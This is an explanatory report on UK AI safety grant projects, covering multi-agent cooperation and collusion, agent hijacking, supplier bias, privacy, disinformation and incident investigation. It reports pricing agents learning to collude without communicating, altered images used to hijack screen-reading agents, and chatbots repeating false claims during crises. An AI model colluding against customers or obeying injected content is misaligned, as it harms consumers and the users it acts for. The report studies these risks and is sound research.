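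Suppose two AI assistants act for different users. Each assistant has £1, which it can keep or put into a shared pot. Money in the pot grows by half, and the assistants then split it equally, regardless of who paid in.

| | B pays in | B keeps its £1 |
|---|---|---|
| A pays in | £1.50 each | A gets 75p, B gets £1.75 |
| A keeps its £1 | A gets £1.75, B gets 75p | £1 each |

If B pays in, A gets £1.75 by keeping its pound and £1.50 by paying in. If B keeps its pound, A gets £1 by doing the same and 75p by paying in. Keeping the pound is worth 25p more either way. Two assistants that each do the best they can for their own user will therefore both keep their money, which game theorists call defection. Each user ends up with £1 instead of £1.50, even though nobody built the assistants to harm each other.

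The same payoffs can also produce collusion. Suppose the two agents set prices for rival shops, and the figures are weekly profits in thousands of pounds. Paying in now means charging a high price, and keeping the pound means undercutting the other shop. Undercutting earns more in a single week, but pricing agents compete every week and can react to each other. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price for good. Over 20 weeks, two agents that both keep their prices high earn £30,000 each. An agent that undercuts in the first week earns £1,750 that week and £1,000 in each of the other 19, or £20,750 in total. An agent that learns from its own profits can learn that high prices earn more, without messaging its rival or being told to collude.

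Cooperation helps everyone in the first example, but in the second it creates a cartel that harms customers. A developer therefore can't solve both problems by training agents to be more cooperative.

Language models do show this tendency. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played a game of sharing network capacity and a Cournot game, in which rival firms each decide how much to produce. The agents tended to cooperate in both games when they had the opportunity. In the Cournot game, cooperating means producing less, which keeps the price up. The results depended on the models and the wording of their instructions, so they show that agents can cooperate this way but not how often they would.

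### Hundreds of assistants sharing one resource

Yali Du's project at King's College London studies cooperation in systems of generative agents. Du co-wrote *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges EPSRC grant UKRI849 but does not mention AISI. The paper is very likely an output of Du's project, because its subject matches closely and its grant number is close to the Leeds project's, UKRI851.

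The researchers imagined an online service that slows down when it gets too many requests. Each assistant does better for its user by sending more requests, but if they all do this, the service slows down for everyone. Programs collecting training data for AI companies have already caused a similar problem, sending so many requests at once that they knocked small code-hosting websites offline.

Willis and colleagues described a game to a model, told it to favour either the group or its own user, and asked it for a strategy in plain English rather than individual moves. The same model then turned the strategy into a short program. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. Programs take little computing power to run, so hundreds can play together, and a developer can read one before releasing it.

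The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. One game was a version of the shared pot with more players, in which the money doubled. In another, the group avoided a disaster only if at least half its members contributed. In the third, players harvested a resource, such as a forest, that regrew only if they left enough of it standing.

Different models did well in different games. In the pot game, Gemini's programs earned good returns for the group even when all of them came from a selfish instruction, because its selfish strategies cooperated more than those of the other models. But in the harvesting game, 64 of its programs achieved only about half of what was possible, even when all of them came from an instruction to favour the group. A developer who tested Gemini only on the pot game would have badly overestimated how well its programs would do in the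 harvesting game.

The researchers then simulated a population of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After every round of games, users tended to copy others whose assistants had earned more. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 rounds and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size. The table gives the average result near the end, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome the group could reach to 100 for the best.

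| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 65 | 4 |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a resource | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with a selfish assistant. The rules of the pot game explain much of this. When the money doubles and is shared among the players, a player gets back 50p of every pound it puts in if there are four players, but only 3p if there are 64. The authors add that some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do well enough for other users to copy them, whereas a group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators.

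These agents could not communicate, build up a reputation or exclude anyone, and the users cared only about earnings. The experiment therefore shows what happens without institutions, and the authors recommend adding some. A real online service has an owner who can charge heavy users or block them. The results changed with how strongly users copied one another, although large groups did worse than small ones throughout. The models were small, and the team ran them at a low reasoning setting to save money.

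### Agents running a mobile network

In the Leeds project, Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nezami and Maryam Hafeez study teams of cooperating agents that manage mobile phone networks, where the danger is poor coordination. One agent might reserve part of the radio spectrum based on local information, while another follows a plan based on different information. The two then compete for the same capacity and calls drop, although neither agent is faulty or pursuing a competing goal.

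Both of the team's papers credit grant UKRI851 and describe it in words that closely match the project's title. The experiments use five agents in a chain. A planner suggests approaches, a coordinator picks one, an allocator sets out how to share the network's capacity, a coder turns that into a program, and an analyser checks the work and sends it back if it finds faults. Each agent has a "persona", a set of instructions to be, for example, cautious, creative or minimalist.

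Nezami, Bano and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tried 32 combinations of personas on five engineering questions, with five attempts at each. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. The analyser's average score, where higher means fewer problems, was about 10 on the first attempt and between 46 and 48 on each later attempt. Feedback clearly helped, but the typical result was still mediocre, though a few combinations came close to 100. A coder told to write minimal code followed the allocator's outline more consistently than the default one.

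In the follow-up, *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent three possible personas and tested all 243 combinations on two tasks. The first was to share out radio capacity while using as little energy as possible, and the second was to move users between parts of the network to even out the load.

Changing an agent's persona raised its average score by as much as 13.9 points, for a coordinator with a long-term persona, and lowered it by as much as 14.3 points, for a planner with a creative one. An allocator instructed to maximise efficiency improved its own score by 11.3 points but lowered the other agents' scores by 1.25 points on average. Nezami and colleagues conclude that operators should test the whole team before using it, because checking each agent alone would miss such effects.

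That advice is sensible, but the 14-point loss in the average score is less alarming than it looks. The average combines three scores, one of which measures whether the agent speaks and behaves in character. The creative planner lost 32 points on that score, while the quality of the team's code rose by half a point. No persona changed code quality by more than 4.5 points. Much of the 14-point loss therefore reflects the planner's failure to act like a creative thinker, which would matter little to phone users.

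Over three rounds of checking and correction, the overall quality of the code rose from 72.5 to 83.4 out of 100. Nearly all of the improvement was in how the code was written, including its type safety and error handling, while the score for how it behaved when it ran stayed at 59. An operator who looked only at the overall score would overestimate how much safer the code had become.

None of this took place on a live network, and the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which also graded much of their work. The project does have good access to the industry. Staff from Ericsson, Amazon's cloud business and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body where Nezami now works, helped write the 2026 paper.

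### Agents that operate a computer

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi lead the Oxford project on agents that use a computer on someone's behalf. Bibi told the Oxford Robotics Institute that such agents already send emails, make bank transactions and book travel. The project aimed to find weaknesses in these agents, devise tests for them and work towards certifying them as safe.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) studies how an attacker could use altered images to hijack agents that decide what to do by looking at the screen. The attacker could do serious harm if the agent can open its user's email or bank account. The acknowledgements list a "UK AISI Fast Grant" as support for Bibi, and "fast grants" was the scheme's original name. But the paper came out in March 2025, about a month after the projects were due to start, so the team must have done most of the work before the money arrived.

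*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of what the grant paid for. In it, Bibi and Torr acknowledge the "2025 UK AISI Systemic Safety Grant" and a UKRI fellowship. The other funders include Microsoft and the European Commission. ML Anthology's page *Bibi, Adel* lists the paper among those at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

The team studied how agents choose between suppliers. An agent that needs a weather forecast usually gets it from an outside service, and several companies may offer one. The team assembled ten groups of five services, where all the services in a group do the same job, such as translation or forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. The team gave every model each request five times, reordering the services so that each was listed first once.

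A fair agent would pick each of the five services 20% of the time. To measure bias, Blankenstein and colleagues added up the gaps between each service's actual share and 20%, and halved the total. The result is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the shares equal. An agent that always picked the same service would score 0.8, the maximum with five services. The team calculated a second score the same way for positions on the list.

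All seven models were biased. Their scores for favouring particular services ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek had the worst score for position bias, at 0.50, because it often just chose a service near the top of the list. Shuffling the list evens out the effect of position but doesn't remove a preference for one company.

Five of the models mostly favoured the same services, which makes the problem systemic. If the biases differed between models, they would partly cancel out across the market, but a shared bias can give one supplier most of the business even if it is no better than its competitors. A failure at that supplier would then affect many users.

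The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the wording of a service's description matched the user's request, but the seven features the team measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling a description changed the choices more than scrambling a name did. After the team gave a small model extra training on text full of references to one service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A company could therefore gain customers by rewriting its description or by getting its name into the text that AI companies train on.

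The team's remedy is a lottery in which a small model picks out the services that can do the job and the system draws one of them at random. The British Academy's grant lottery uses the same design. The model almost never let in an unsuitable service, but it left out about one in nine of the suitable ones, and nearly a quarter when only two qualified, which means the companies wrongly left out get no business from that request.

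It's also debatable whether equal shares are the right goal. Random choice is fair to suppliers, but services that do the same job can differ in price, speed or reliability, and most users would want the better one. The requests were artificial and in English, the services all came from one marketplace, and newer models have replaced the ones the team tested. The study also falls far short of certifying an agent as safe, the project's most ambitious aim.

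### Confidential computing and artificial road scenes

When a hospital sends patient notes to an AI model on a cloud company's computers, it has to trust the company not to look at them. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London are working on this problem in C3Infer, a project on "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it.

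The usual method is confidential computing, in which a feature of the processor shields a calculation from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. It used to be impractical for large models. One part of the process is encrypting the link between the processor and the graphics chip, which now adds less than 7% to the work of running a small model and almost nothing for a larger one, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Designers achieved that speed by giving up some protection against physical tampering, so the hospital would still have to trust anyone with physical access to the hardware.

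Qian Lu, Vasile Palade and Huw Davis at Coventry University are studying the artificial data that developers use for self-driving vehicles. Generated scenes are useful for rare events that would be unsafe to stage, such as a child running into the road. But if the scenes are wrong, the vehicle may learn the wrong behaviour, and every manufacturer that uses the same generator could have the same fault.

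### Finding people from their photos

Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford lead PRIV-LOC, the Southampton project. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025), they and their co-authors tested 25 AI models that can interpret images to see how accurately a stalker could use one to find out where someone had taken a photo.

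The team removed location data from the image files so that the models could use only the picture itself. They asked each model to guess the country, city, neighbourhood and exact spot, with coordinates, and measured the distance between the guess and the true location. The images came from four collections, and the results varied greatly between them.

| Type of image | Best model's result |
|---|---|
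| Photos like those on social media | 61% within 1 km |
| Outdoor photos from Flickr, small set | 23% within 1 km |
| Outdoor photos from Flickr, large set | 19% within 1 km |
| Street views from around the world | 12% within 100 km |

GPT-4.1 was the best model on all four image collections. The social media photos were much easier to locate, probably because about 85% of them contain writing, such as a shop sign. A holiday photo taken outside a café may therefore reveal where it was taken, while a picture of an ordinary road usually won't. Naming just the country was much easier, and OpenAI's o3 did so correctly for an average of 77.5% of images across the four collections.

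The headline figure of 61% is a rough estimate. Every model's score on that collection is a whole number, which suggests that the team used about 100 of its 1,000 photos. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and GPT-4.1's one-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too small to show which model is better. The main privacy finding still holds, because several widely available models located about half the photos or more.

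Commercial developers can train their models to refuse such requests. That does not help with models that anyone can download and run, and the best of these, Qwen 2.5, located 36% of the social media photos. Grainge and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the models' accuracy, who uses them and what the law allows.

PRIV-LOC was meant to reduce the risk as well as measure it, but this study only measures it. Other researchers are working on countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which cites the Southampton study, proposes using an image-generating model to hide the clues in a photo before its owner posts it.

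The other privacy project, WearAI, is about devices such as smart glasses that use AI to interpret their surroundings. Mark McGill, Richard Jones and Tanaya Guha, at Glasgow and Edinburgh, are examining the vulnerabilities these devices create for society. Unlike someone who posts a photo, a passer-by in view of a stranger's glasses has not chosen to share their image.

### Investment advice and hard choices

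Two projects are about AI that helps people make decisions. Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis at Edinburgh lead AEGIS (Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies). In finance, AISI wanted to make sure that regulators and professionals could respond when AI fails. One such failure would be a guide giving thousands of investors the same bad advice at once.

At Oxford, Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are applying Chang's theory of hard choices to AI. The theory starts from an argument about small improvements. Suppose a surgeon is offered a research post in London and a post at a small hospital in Wales, near her parents. After weeks of thought, she doesn't believe that either job is better. The natural conclusion would be that they are equally good.

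Now the London hospital raises its offer by £500 a year. If the old offer was exactly as good as the Welsh job, the new one must be better than the Welsh job, and she should take it. But the extra £500 doesn't settle the matter for her, and it would be odd if it did. So the two jobs were not equal. Neither was better, yet she can still compare them. Chang says that such options are "on a par".

This is a problem for any system that scores each option and recommends the highest. If it gives the old London offer 70 points and the new one 70.1, the Welsh job needs a score that is not above, below or equal to either of those, and no such number exists. If the designer gives the Welsh job 70, the system will recommend the new London offer over it solely because of the £500. Any other score would rank the Welsh job above or below the old London offer, although the surgeon considers neither better.

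However, this argument alone doesn't show that parity is a separate relation. Perhaps one job is better and the surgeon can't tell which. A small pay rise would then leave her just as undecided, because she still wouldn't know which was better. Or perhaps "better job" is too vague to have a definite answer here. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang distinguishes parity from indeterminacy by holding that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never acceptable in itself. On her view, the reasons that the world provides have run out, and the surgeon has to commit herself to one of the two lives. That seems true to how people experience such decisions, but someone who thinks the choice is merely vague could also say that she has to commit herself.

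In earlier work, Chang concluded that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* criticises this view, among others. It argues that people have long let software make decisions for them even though it couldn't recognise a hard choice, and that waiting for a human often defeats the purpose of automation.

The objection about automation is strong for agents that manage a phone network, where decisions come too quickly for anyone to approve. It is much weaker against the Oxford project, where a person makes the decision. Hawes told the Oxford Robotics Institute that the aim was decision-support AI, which helps people structure a choice in line with their own priorities. Older software rarely advised anyone on which job to take, but Hawes says a growing number of people now use AI for life-changing decisions.

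A harder problem is how the system would recognise parity. The surgeon would look equally undecided whether she knew too little about the Welsh hospital or the jobs were on a par. The system should help her find out more in the first case, but if the jobs are on a par, more facts won't help, and it should tell her that the decision is hers.

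## What did the projects on work, health, law and disinformation study and find?

The other ten projects study AI in particular settings, such as clinics, courts and hazardous industrial sites, or its effect on what people believe. The Alan Turing Institute's team has published a report on disinformation after attacks and riots. Carl Macrae at Nottingham has published a tool to help health services prepare for accidents involving AI. Queen Mary's researchers are developing guidance with trade unions. The AI Security Institute described the aims of the remaining seven projects when it announced the awards.

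### Disinformation after attacks and riots

After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, extremist groups used false claims about his identity to organise anti-Muslim protests, which turned into days of rioting. The Turing Institute's report *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, by Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald, examines how AI contributes to events like this.

Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had played a part, from Southport to the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025. These cases show that the problem recurs, but measuring how common it is would also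 require a comparable count of crises in which AI played no part.

People use AI in a crisis to make false or inflammatory material, to spread it, and to find out what is going on. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) gives examples of each. After the Southport attack, people made AI songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they linked to the killer. After the Bondi attack, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries, and the image drew more than 10 million views.

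Governments do this too. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that received over 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated clip of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran, according to Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*. The clip appeared to show a precise strike on the prison gates, but the real attack killed civilians.

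Some people who make misleading images mean no harm. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, amateur detectives used AI to sharpen the FBI's blurry photos of a suspect. The sharpened versions contained made-up detail, and some changed the shape of his face, which could have led people to identify the wrong man.

Money seems to drive much of the spread of false information. The website Channel3Now first published the false name for the Southport suspect. Its owners had set it up through a service that offers AI-generated content to people who want a passive income. Regent (2026), in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, reports over 2,000 AI sites that look like news. After a driver rammed a car into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker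 came from inauthentic accounts that appeared to be after advertising revenue.

The third problem involves chatbots. A chatbot has no training data on something that happened an hour ago, so it searches the web and may repeat whatever is spreading there. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, misidentified old footage of an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Grok also named an innocent person as Kirk's killer. This is the most clearly systemic of the three problems, because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

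It's harder to say how much difference AI made. A parliamentary inquiry into the Southport riots blamed the lack of facts about the suspect, which left room for misinformation. A person could have invented the false name as easily as AI could. Stockwell cites an analysis that found people were three times as likely to view violent, xenophobic AI material about Southport as content made without AI. But views are a poor measure of harm, and none of these figures shows that AI led anyone to join the riots who wouldn't have done so anyway.

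### What the Turing team recommended

The team wants the government to have an AI-specific crisis plan, with indicators and severity thresholds at which officials would step in. Officials would agree in advance how to share data with AI companies. The companies would show prominent warnings when users ask a chatbot about an unfolding event, and would share intelligence on threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The team also wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look at how people profit from AI disinformation as part of a consultation on fraudulent advertising.

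The Ofcom proposal fits the evidence best. Channel3Now and the Liverpool accounts apparently posted to make money, so cutting off their income would work whether or not AI wrote the posts. Severity thresholds would be harder to apply. The false name given for the Southport attacker spread within hours, so officials would have to judge how serious a rumour was before they knew much about it.

AI may also help with the response. Stockwell points to SMART, a tool for analysing social media, which mapped how fast the Southport rumours spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. He also describes a test of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. About 2,000 believers talked to it, and their confidence in the theories fell by 20%, in some cases for up to two months. However, DebunkBot relies on a large body of knowledge about established theories, which doesn't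 exist for rumours in the first hours after an attack.

In November 2025 Stockwell sent evidence from the team's work to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, for a case on AI material from the Israel–Iran conflict. He suggested building fact-checking into social media and messaging apps, as LINE has done in Taiwan. Users there can submit a link to a chatbot, which compares it with claims that fact-checkers have already examined and offers to pass on anything it can't match. The chatbot handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. Stockwell's submission does not show that the Board relied on the team's evidence.

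Stockwell's subject also came up at a meeting of officials, charities and academics at the British Embassy in Warsaw, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. British newspapers and local radio covered the report. All of this shows that the work reached people, but evidence that it changed a government department's plans is harder to find.

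### AI agents that check information

Michael Bronstein at Oxford is working with Reihaneh Rabbany and Shenyang Huang in Montreal on AI agents that help users judge whether content is reliable. A good agent would be useful in the crises that the Turing team studied, but the task is difficult even for an accurate system.

If an agent correctly classified 90% of true posts and 90% of false ones, half of its warnings could still be wrong. Among 1,000 posts about an attack, of which 100 were false, it would flag 90 false posts and 90 true ones. Users would soon ignore its warnings or stop believing accurate reports. The agent would do better if it could respond that there isn't enough evidence yet, which the chatbots in Stockwell's examples failed to do.

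### How crash investigators learn from accidents

Macrae's project at Nottingham is about what happens after AI has caused harm. He set out to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them, and aviation is an obvious model. He had already written a chapter, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, on what the governance of AI safety needs to learn from air crash investigators. An investigation into an air crash usually goes like this:

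1. The airline or the authorities report the accident to an independent national agency, such as Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.
2. Investigators secure the wreckage, the maintenance logs and the two "black boxes", which record flight data and sound from the cockpit.
3. They bring in experts from the airline and the manufacturers, who know the equipment, but keep control of the findings.
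4. They reconstruct what happened and work out why each safeguard failed. This covers training, working hours and design as well as the pilots' actions.
5. They publish a report with recommendations for named organisations, which have to reply.

Courts, not investigators, decide who is to blame and who should pay, so pilots and engineers speak more freely. If the cause is a faulty part, regulators can order every airline to replace it.

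England's health service has borrowed much of this. Staff record an incident in a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). The hospital then uses the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to decide how to respond. The framework emphasises learning over blame, and hospitals are expected to involve patients and families. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, an independent agency, investigates a few problems that hold lessons for the whole country. Macrae helped create its predecessor, according to Clark in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*. The biggest difference from aviation is that hospitals carry out most investigations themselves, into harm on their own wards.

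AI has nothing comparable across industries. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the public databases of AI incidents mostly collect press reports, and that nobody has investigated most of the cases in them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says that collecting more reports won't reduce the risk unless somebody works out the causes. That review describes an experiment in which a researcher used language models to suggest causes from incident reports. The method saves time, but a model can't recover facts that the journalist who wrote the report never had.

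Traditional investigators can investigate accidents involving AI when they have enough access. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates air crashes, found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had developed the system, employed the driver and run the tests, so most of the evidence was in one place, which was a big advantage for the investigators.

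### One wrong word in a hospital letter

In a hospital, the evidence is usually more scattered. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and write it up. NHS England has told hospitals to adopt them "at pace". The doctor is supposed to check the text, but errors are easy to miss because the writing is fluent and mostly right.

Suppose a woman with arthritis tells her consultant that she takes 15mg of methotrexate once a week. The drug is dangerous if taken every day. The scribe's letter gives the dose as 15mg daily, and the consultant, who is running late, approves it after a few seconds. The woman's GP surgery copies the new dose into her prescription, and a member of staff dismisses an automatic warning because the dose came from a specialist. The pharmacist has doubts but sees that the prescription matches the hospital's letter. Nine days later the woman is back in hospital with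 a dangerously low white blood cell count, from which she recovers.

Good investigators would notice that the consultant had approved hundreds of accurate letters before this one, and that people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. They would also notice that the surgery and the pharmacy had both checked the dose against the same letter, so both checks depended on the consultant's. Poor investigators would conclude that the consultant should have read the letter properly, and the hospital would send all its doctors a reminder.

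So far, this is what a good investigator would do after any medication error. When the error involves AI, four parts of the job are harder. They match the four headings in Macrae's assessment tool, *Systemic AI Safety* (Macrae, 2026), which has three questions for health organisations under each.

**Noticing that AI was involved.** Ward staff see a patient who has taken too much methotrexate, but her blood tests don't show that an AI scribe was involved. If a nurse does realise this, LFPSE files the report under "IT issues", according to RLDatix's *AI and Patient Safety*. RLDatix sells incident-reporting software, so it has an interest in finding fault with the current system. If it is right, an analyst looking for similar scribe errors would have to separate them from reports of problems such as broken printers and frozen screens. Macrae's questions include who will monitor AI continuously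 and who will decide when a warning sign calls for action.

When something goes wrong, the evidence is spread across several organisations. The hospital has the letter and a record of how long the consultant spent on it. The surgery can identify who dismissed the warning. The company that sells the scribe may have the recording of the consultation, unless it has already deleted it. The scribe runs on another company's language model, which that company may have updated since. Unlike an air crash investigator, who can demand the black boxes, a hospital can only ask for what its contracts entitle it to. It therefore has to settle in advance how long the supplier must keep recordings and who may see them.

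**Explaining the error.** A language model can give different answers to the same input, so if investigators played the recording back once and got a correct letter, that would prove very little. They need to repeat the test many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose they play the recording 1,000 times and get the wrong dose in 40 letters. They then notice that the hospital's letter template has a box labelled "daily dose". They relabel it "dose and frequency", play the recording another 1,000 times, and get one wrong letter.

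The problem therefore came from combining the company's model with the hospital's template. The company would have found nothing wrong if it had tested the model alone, and the template had caused no trouble while doctors filled it in themselves.

Suppose 100 hospitals use this scribe with the same template, and each sends 50 letters a month about medicines that patients take weekly. If the 4% error rate applies to all 5,000 letters, 200 a month contain the wrong dose. If doctors catch 98% of these errors, four a month still go out uncorrected. An average hospital would see one such case about every two years and would reasonably treat it as bad luck. Somebody would have to combine all the hospitals' cases to see the pattern. Every hospital would then need to change its template, but no single hospital has the authority to make the others do so.

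*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) sorts the causes of such failures into five categories, and Macrae uses the same categories in the new tool. They stop an investigator from deciding too early that the software or the doctor was the cause.

| Source of risk | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Structural | The surgery and pharmacy both relied on the hospital's letter |
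| Organisational | The clinic was running late |
| Technological | The model filled in a box labelled "daily dose" |
| Epistemic | Nobody knew how often the scribe got doses wrong |
| Cultural | Doctors had come to treat approving letters as a formality |

### How useful is the assessment tool?

Macrae's questions are good, and a hospital could work through them before buying a scribe. But many are about who should coordinate the monitoring, oversee responsibility for the risks and make sure that improvements happen. Aviation law settles most of those questions for airlines. Macrae leaves them to the organisations that use the tool, which might all have given different answers in the methotrexate case. He does say that health services can build on what they already have, and that the new requirements are mainly for collaboration across the whole system.

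Others have reached similar conclusions. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, recommends extending the principles of the NHS incident framework to AI, with developers and health providers sharing responsibility for monitoring and reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing incidents to how developers built the agent and the circumstances in which it was working. A hospital that let an agent book appointments or order tests would need this kind of analysis as well as Macrae's, because Macrae's categories cover little of what happens inside the software.

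It's unclear how much of this work the AISI grant paid for. The tool is part of what Macrae calls the AISIM project, which is probably the AISI-funded one, given how closely the subjects match. Much of the research behind it predates the grants. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), published a year before the grants began, he analysed 40 in-depth interviews with people who develop, manage or regulate AI in health care.

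He also led a project in 2023–24 on how organisations can learn from failures of autonomous systems. According to Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents*, the Lloyd's Register Foundation and a University of York programme funded it, and the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, was a partner. Regulators and clinicians helped to write a detailed scenario of a health care failure for a simulated investigation, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York.

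The AISI grant therefore seems to have extended research that was well under way. That was probably a sensible use of a small award, since Macrae already had the contacts and the method. However, the regulator was involved through the earlier project, so its involvement is not evidence that it uses the new tool.

### Workers, machine operators and council staff

Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, Work for AI Safety, studies how workers can spot and respond to AI risks in their workplaces. Pharmacists and receptionists, for example, would probably notice strange doses before they showed up in any national database. According to the university, project researcher Claudine Tinsman and union leaders are jointly developing frameworks for monitoring those risks. The team intends to turn the frameworks into guidance for front-line staff. No project report has been found yet.

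The union leaders are helping to design the guidance, which makes it more likely to work in practice. A union can also protect a member who reports a fault that her employer would prefer to ignore. But only about a fifth of UK employees belong to a union, so many people who work with AI would need another way to raise concerns.

Caitlin Bentley's team at King's College London is studying how automation affects the skills of people who operate "cyber-physical systems", or machinery controlled by software. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves the operators of such systems to deal with emergencies while taking over the routine work that keeps them in practice.

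Better software makes this worse. Suppose a self-steering ship needs its remote operator to take over once in every 1,000 hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year would take over once or twice a year. If the system became ten times as reliable, the operator would take over about once every six years, probably in conditions too difficult for the computer. The ship may well be safer overall, but the operator will need regular practice in a simulator to be any use in an emergency. Bentley's partners at Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics should know what that training would have to cover.

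At Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin, Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh are assessing the risks of using AI in local government decisions. A council may make worse decisions even if its model works perfectly. For example, it could train a system on residents' complaints and use it to decide which roads to repair first. The system might predict complaints very accurately, but the council would then send repair crews to the streets where people complain most, which are not necessarily those in the worst condition. The road inspectors, the "boots on the ground" of the project's title, know which roads are worst.

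### Clinics, courts and hazardous sites

Haris Shuaib's project at Newton's Tree, CLIO, is about integrating language models into clinical care and overseeing them there. The methotrexate case shows why oversight is difficult. If 4% of letters about weekly medicines are wrong, a hospital that checks 50 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If only one letter in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 5%. The hospital would then have to check about 3,000 letters to be 95% sure of finding an error, which would take five years at 50 letters a month. A company with software in several hospitals could find rare errors much sooner by pooling the hospitals' checks, if they agreed to share the data.

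John Keers, Jun Liu and Niall McCarroll at Ulster University are studying the use of AI agents in judges' decisions. A judge who asks simpler software to summarise a document has chosen that document, but an agent might go through 200 documents by itself, pick the 12 that seem relevant and draft a judgment based on those. The judge could read the draft carefully and rewrite parts of it, yet never see a letter that would have changed the outcome. An appeal court would have the same difficulty, because it normally works from the judge's reasons and the two sides' arguments. A record of what the agent read and left out would help, but only if someone had time to check it.

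The project from East Anglia and Sussex, BRA(AI)N, is about resilience and accountability in the use of AI. It probably concerns education, in which case a typical example would be a student whose university accuses her of cheating because software flagged her essay. The lecturer trusted the software, the university bought it, and the company that made it probably advised customers not to rely on the result alone. Each can blame another, and the student has nobody to appeal to who can explain the decision.

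The last of the ten, SAFEHAZ, is about using AI safely in high-hazard environments. Martin Thomson of the Health and Safety Executive's research centre leads it with Richard Waine of Emlyn Square. Dangerous sites such as refineries rely on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another should prevent the accident. If each of two layers fails once in every 100 times it is needed, both will fail together only once in 10,000, provided the layers are independent.

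AI could undermine this without anyone noticing. Suppose the site's managers use the same model to interpret alarms and check maintenance records, and a flaw in the model causes a tenth of each layer's failures, always in both layers at once. Both layers would then fail together about once in 925 times, almost 11 times as often as the safety calculation assumed. Engineers who tested each layer separately would find it as reliable as before.

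SAFEHAZ has an advantage over the other nine projects in getting its results used. Its researchers work for the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator that inspects many of these sites, which could add their findings to its own guidance without first persuading another organisation.

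## How did the Challenge Fund differ, and whom did it fund?

AISI ran the £5 million Challenge Fund without UKRI. Academic institutions and non-profit organisations in any country could apply at any time while the fund was open. AISI staff then helped shortlisted applicants to write their full proposals. The systemic grants differed in all these respects. AISI published a list of the systemic grant winners, but no such list has been found for the Challenge Fund. The most likely recipients found so far are two researchers in Cambridge, though it's not certain that their grant came from this fund.

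AISI was also trying to start a new field with the systemic grants and wanted ideas from people it had never heard of, whereas it mainly wanted the Challenge Fund to help with problems it was already working on. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for keeping it safe, and that the institute set up the fund to get more good research on closing the gap. Applicants could propose other topics, but AISI said it was particularly interested in its own priority areas.

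### Open to the world, but not to companies

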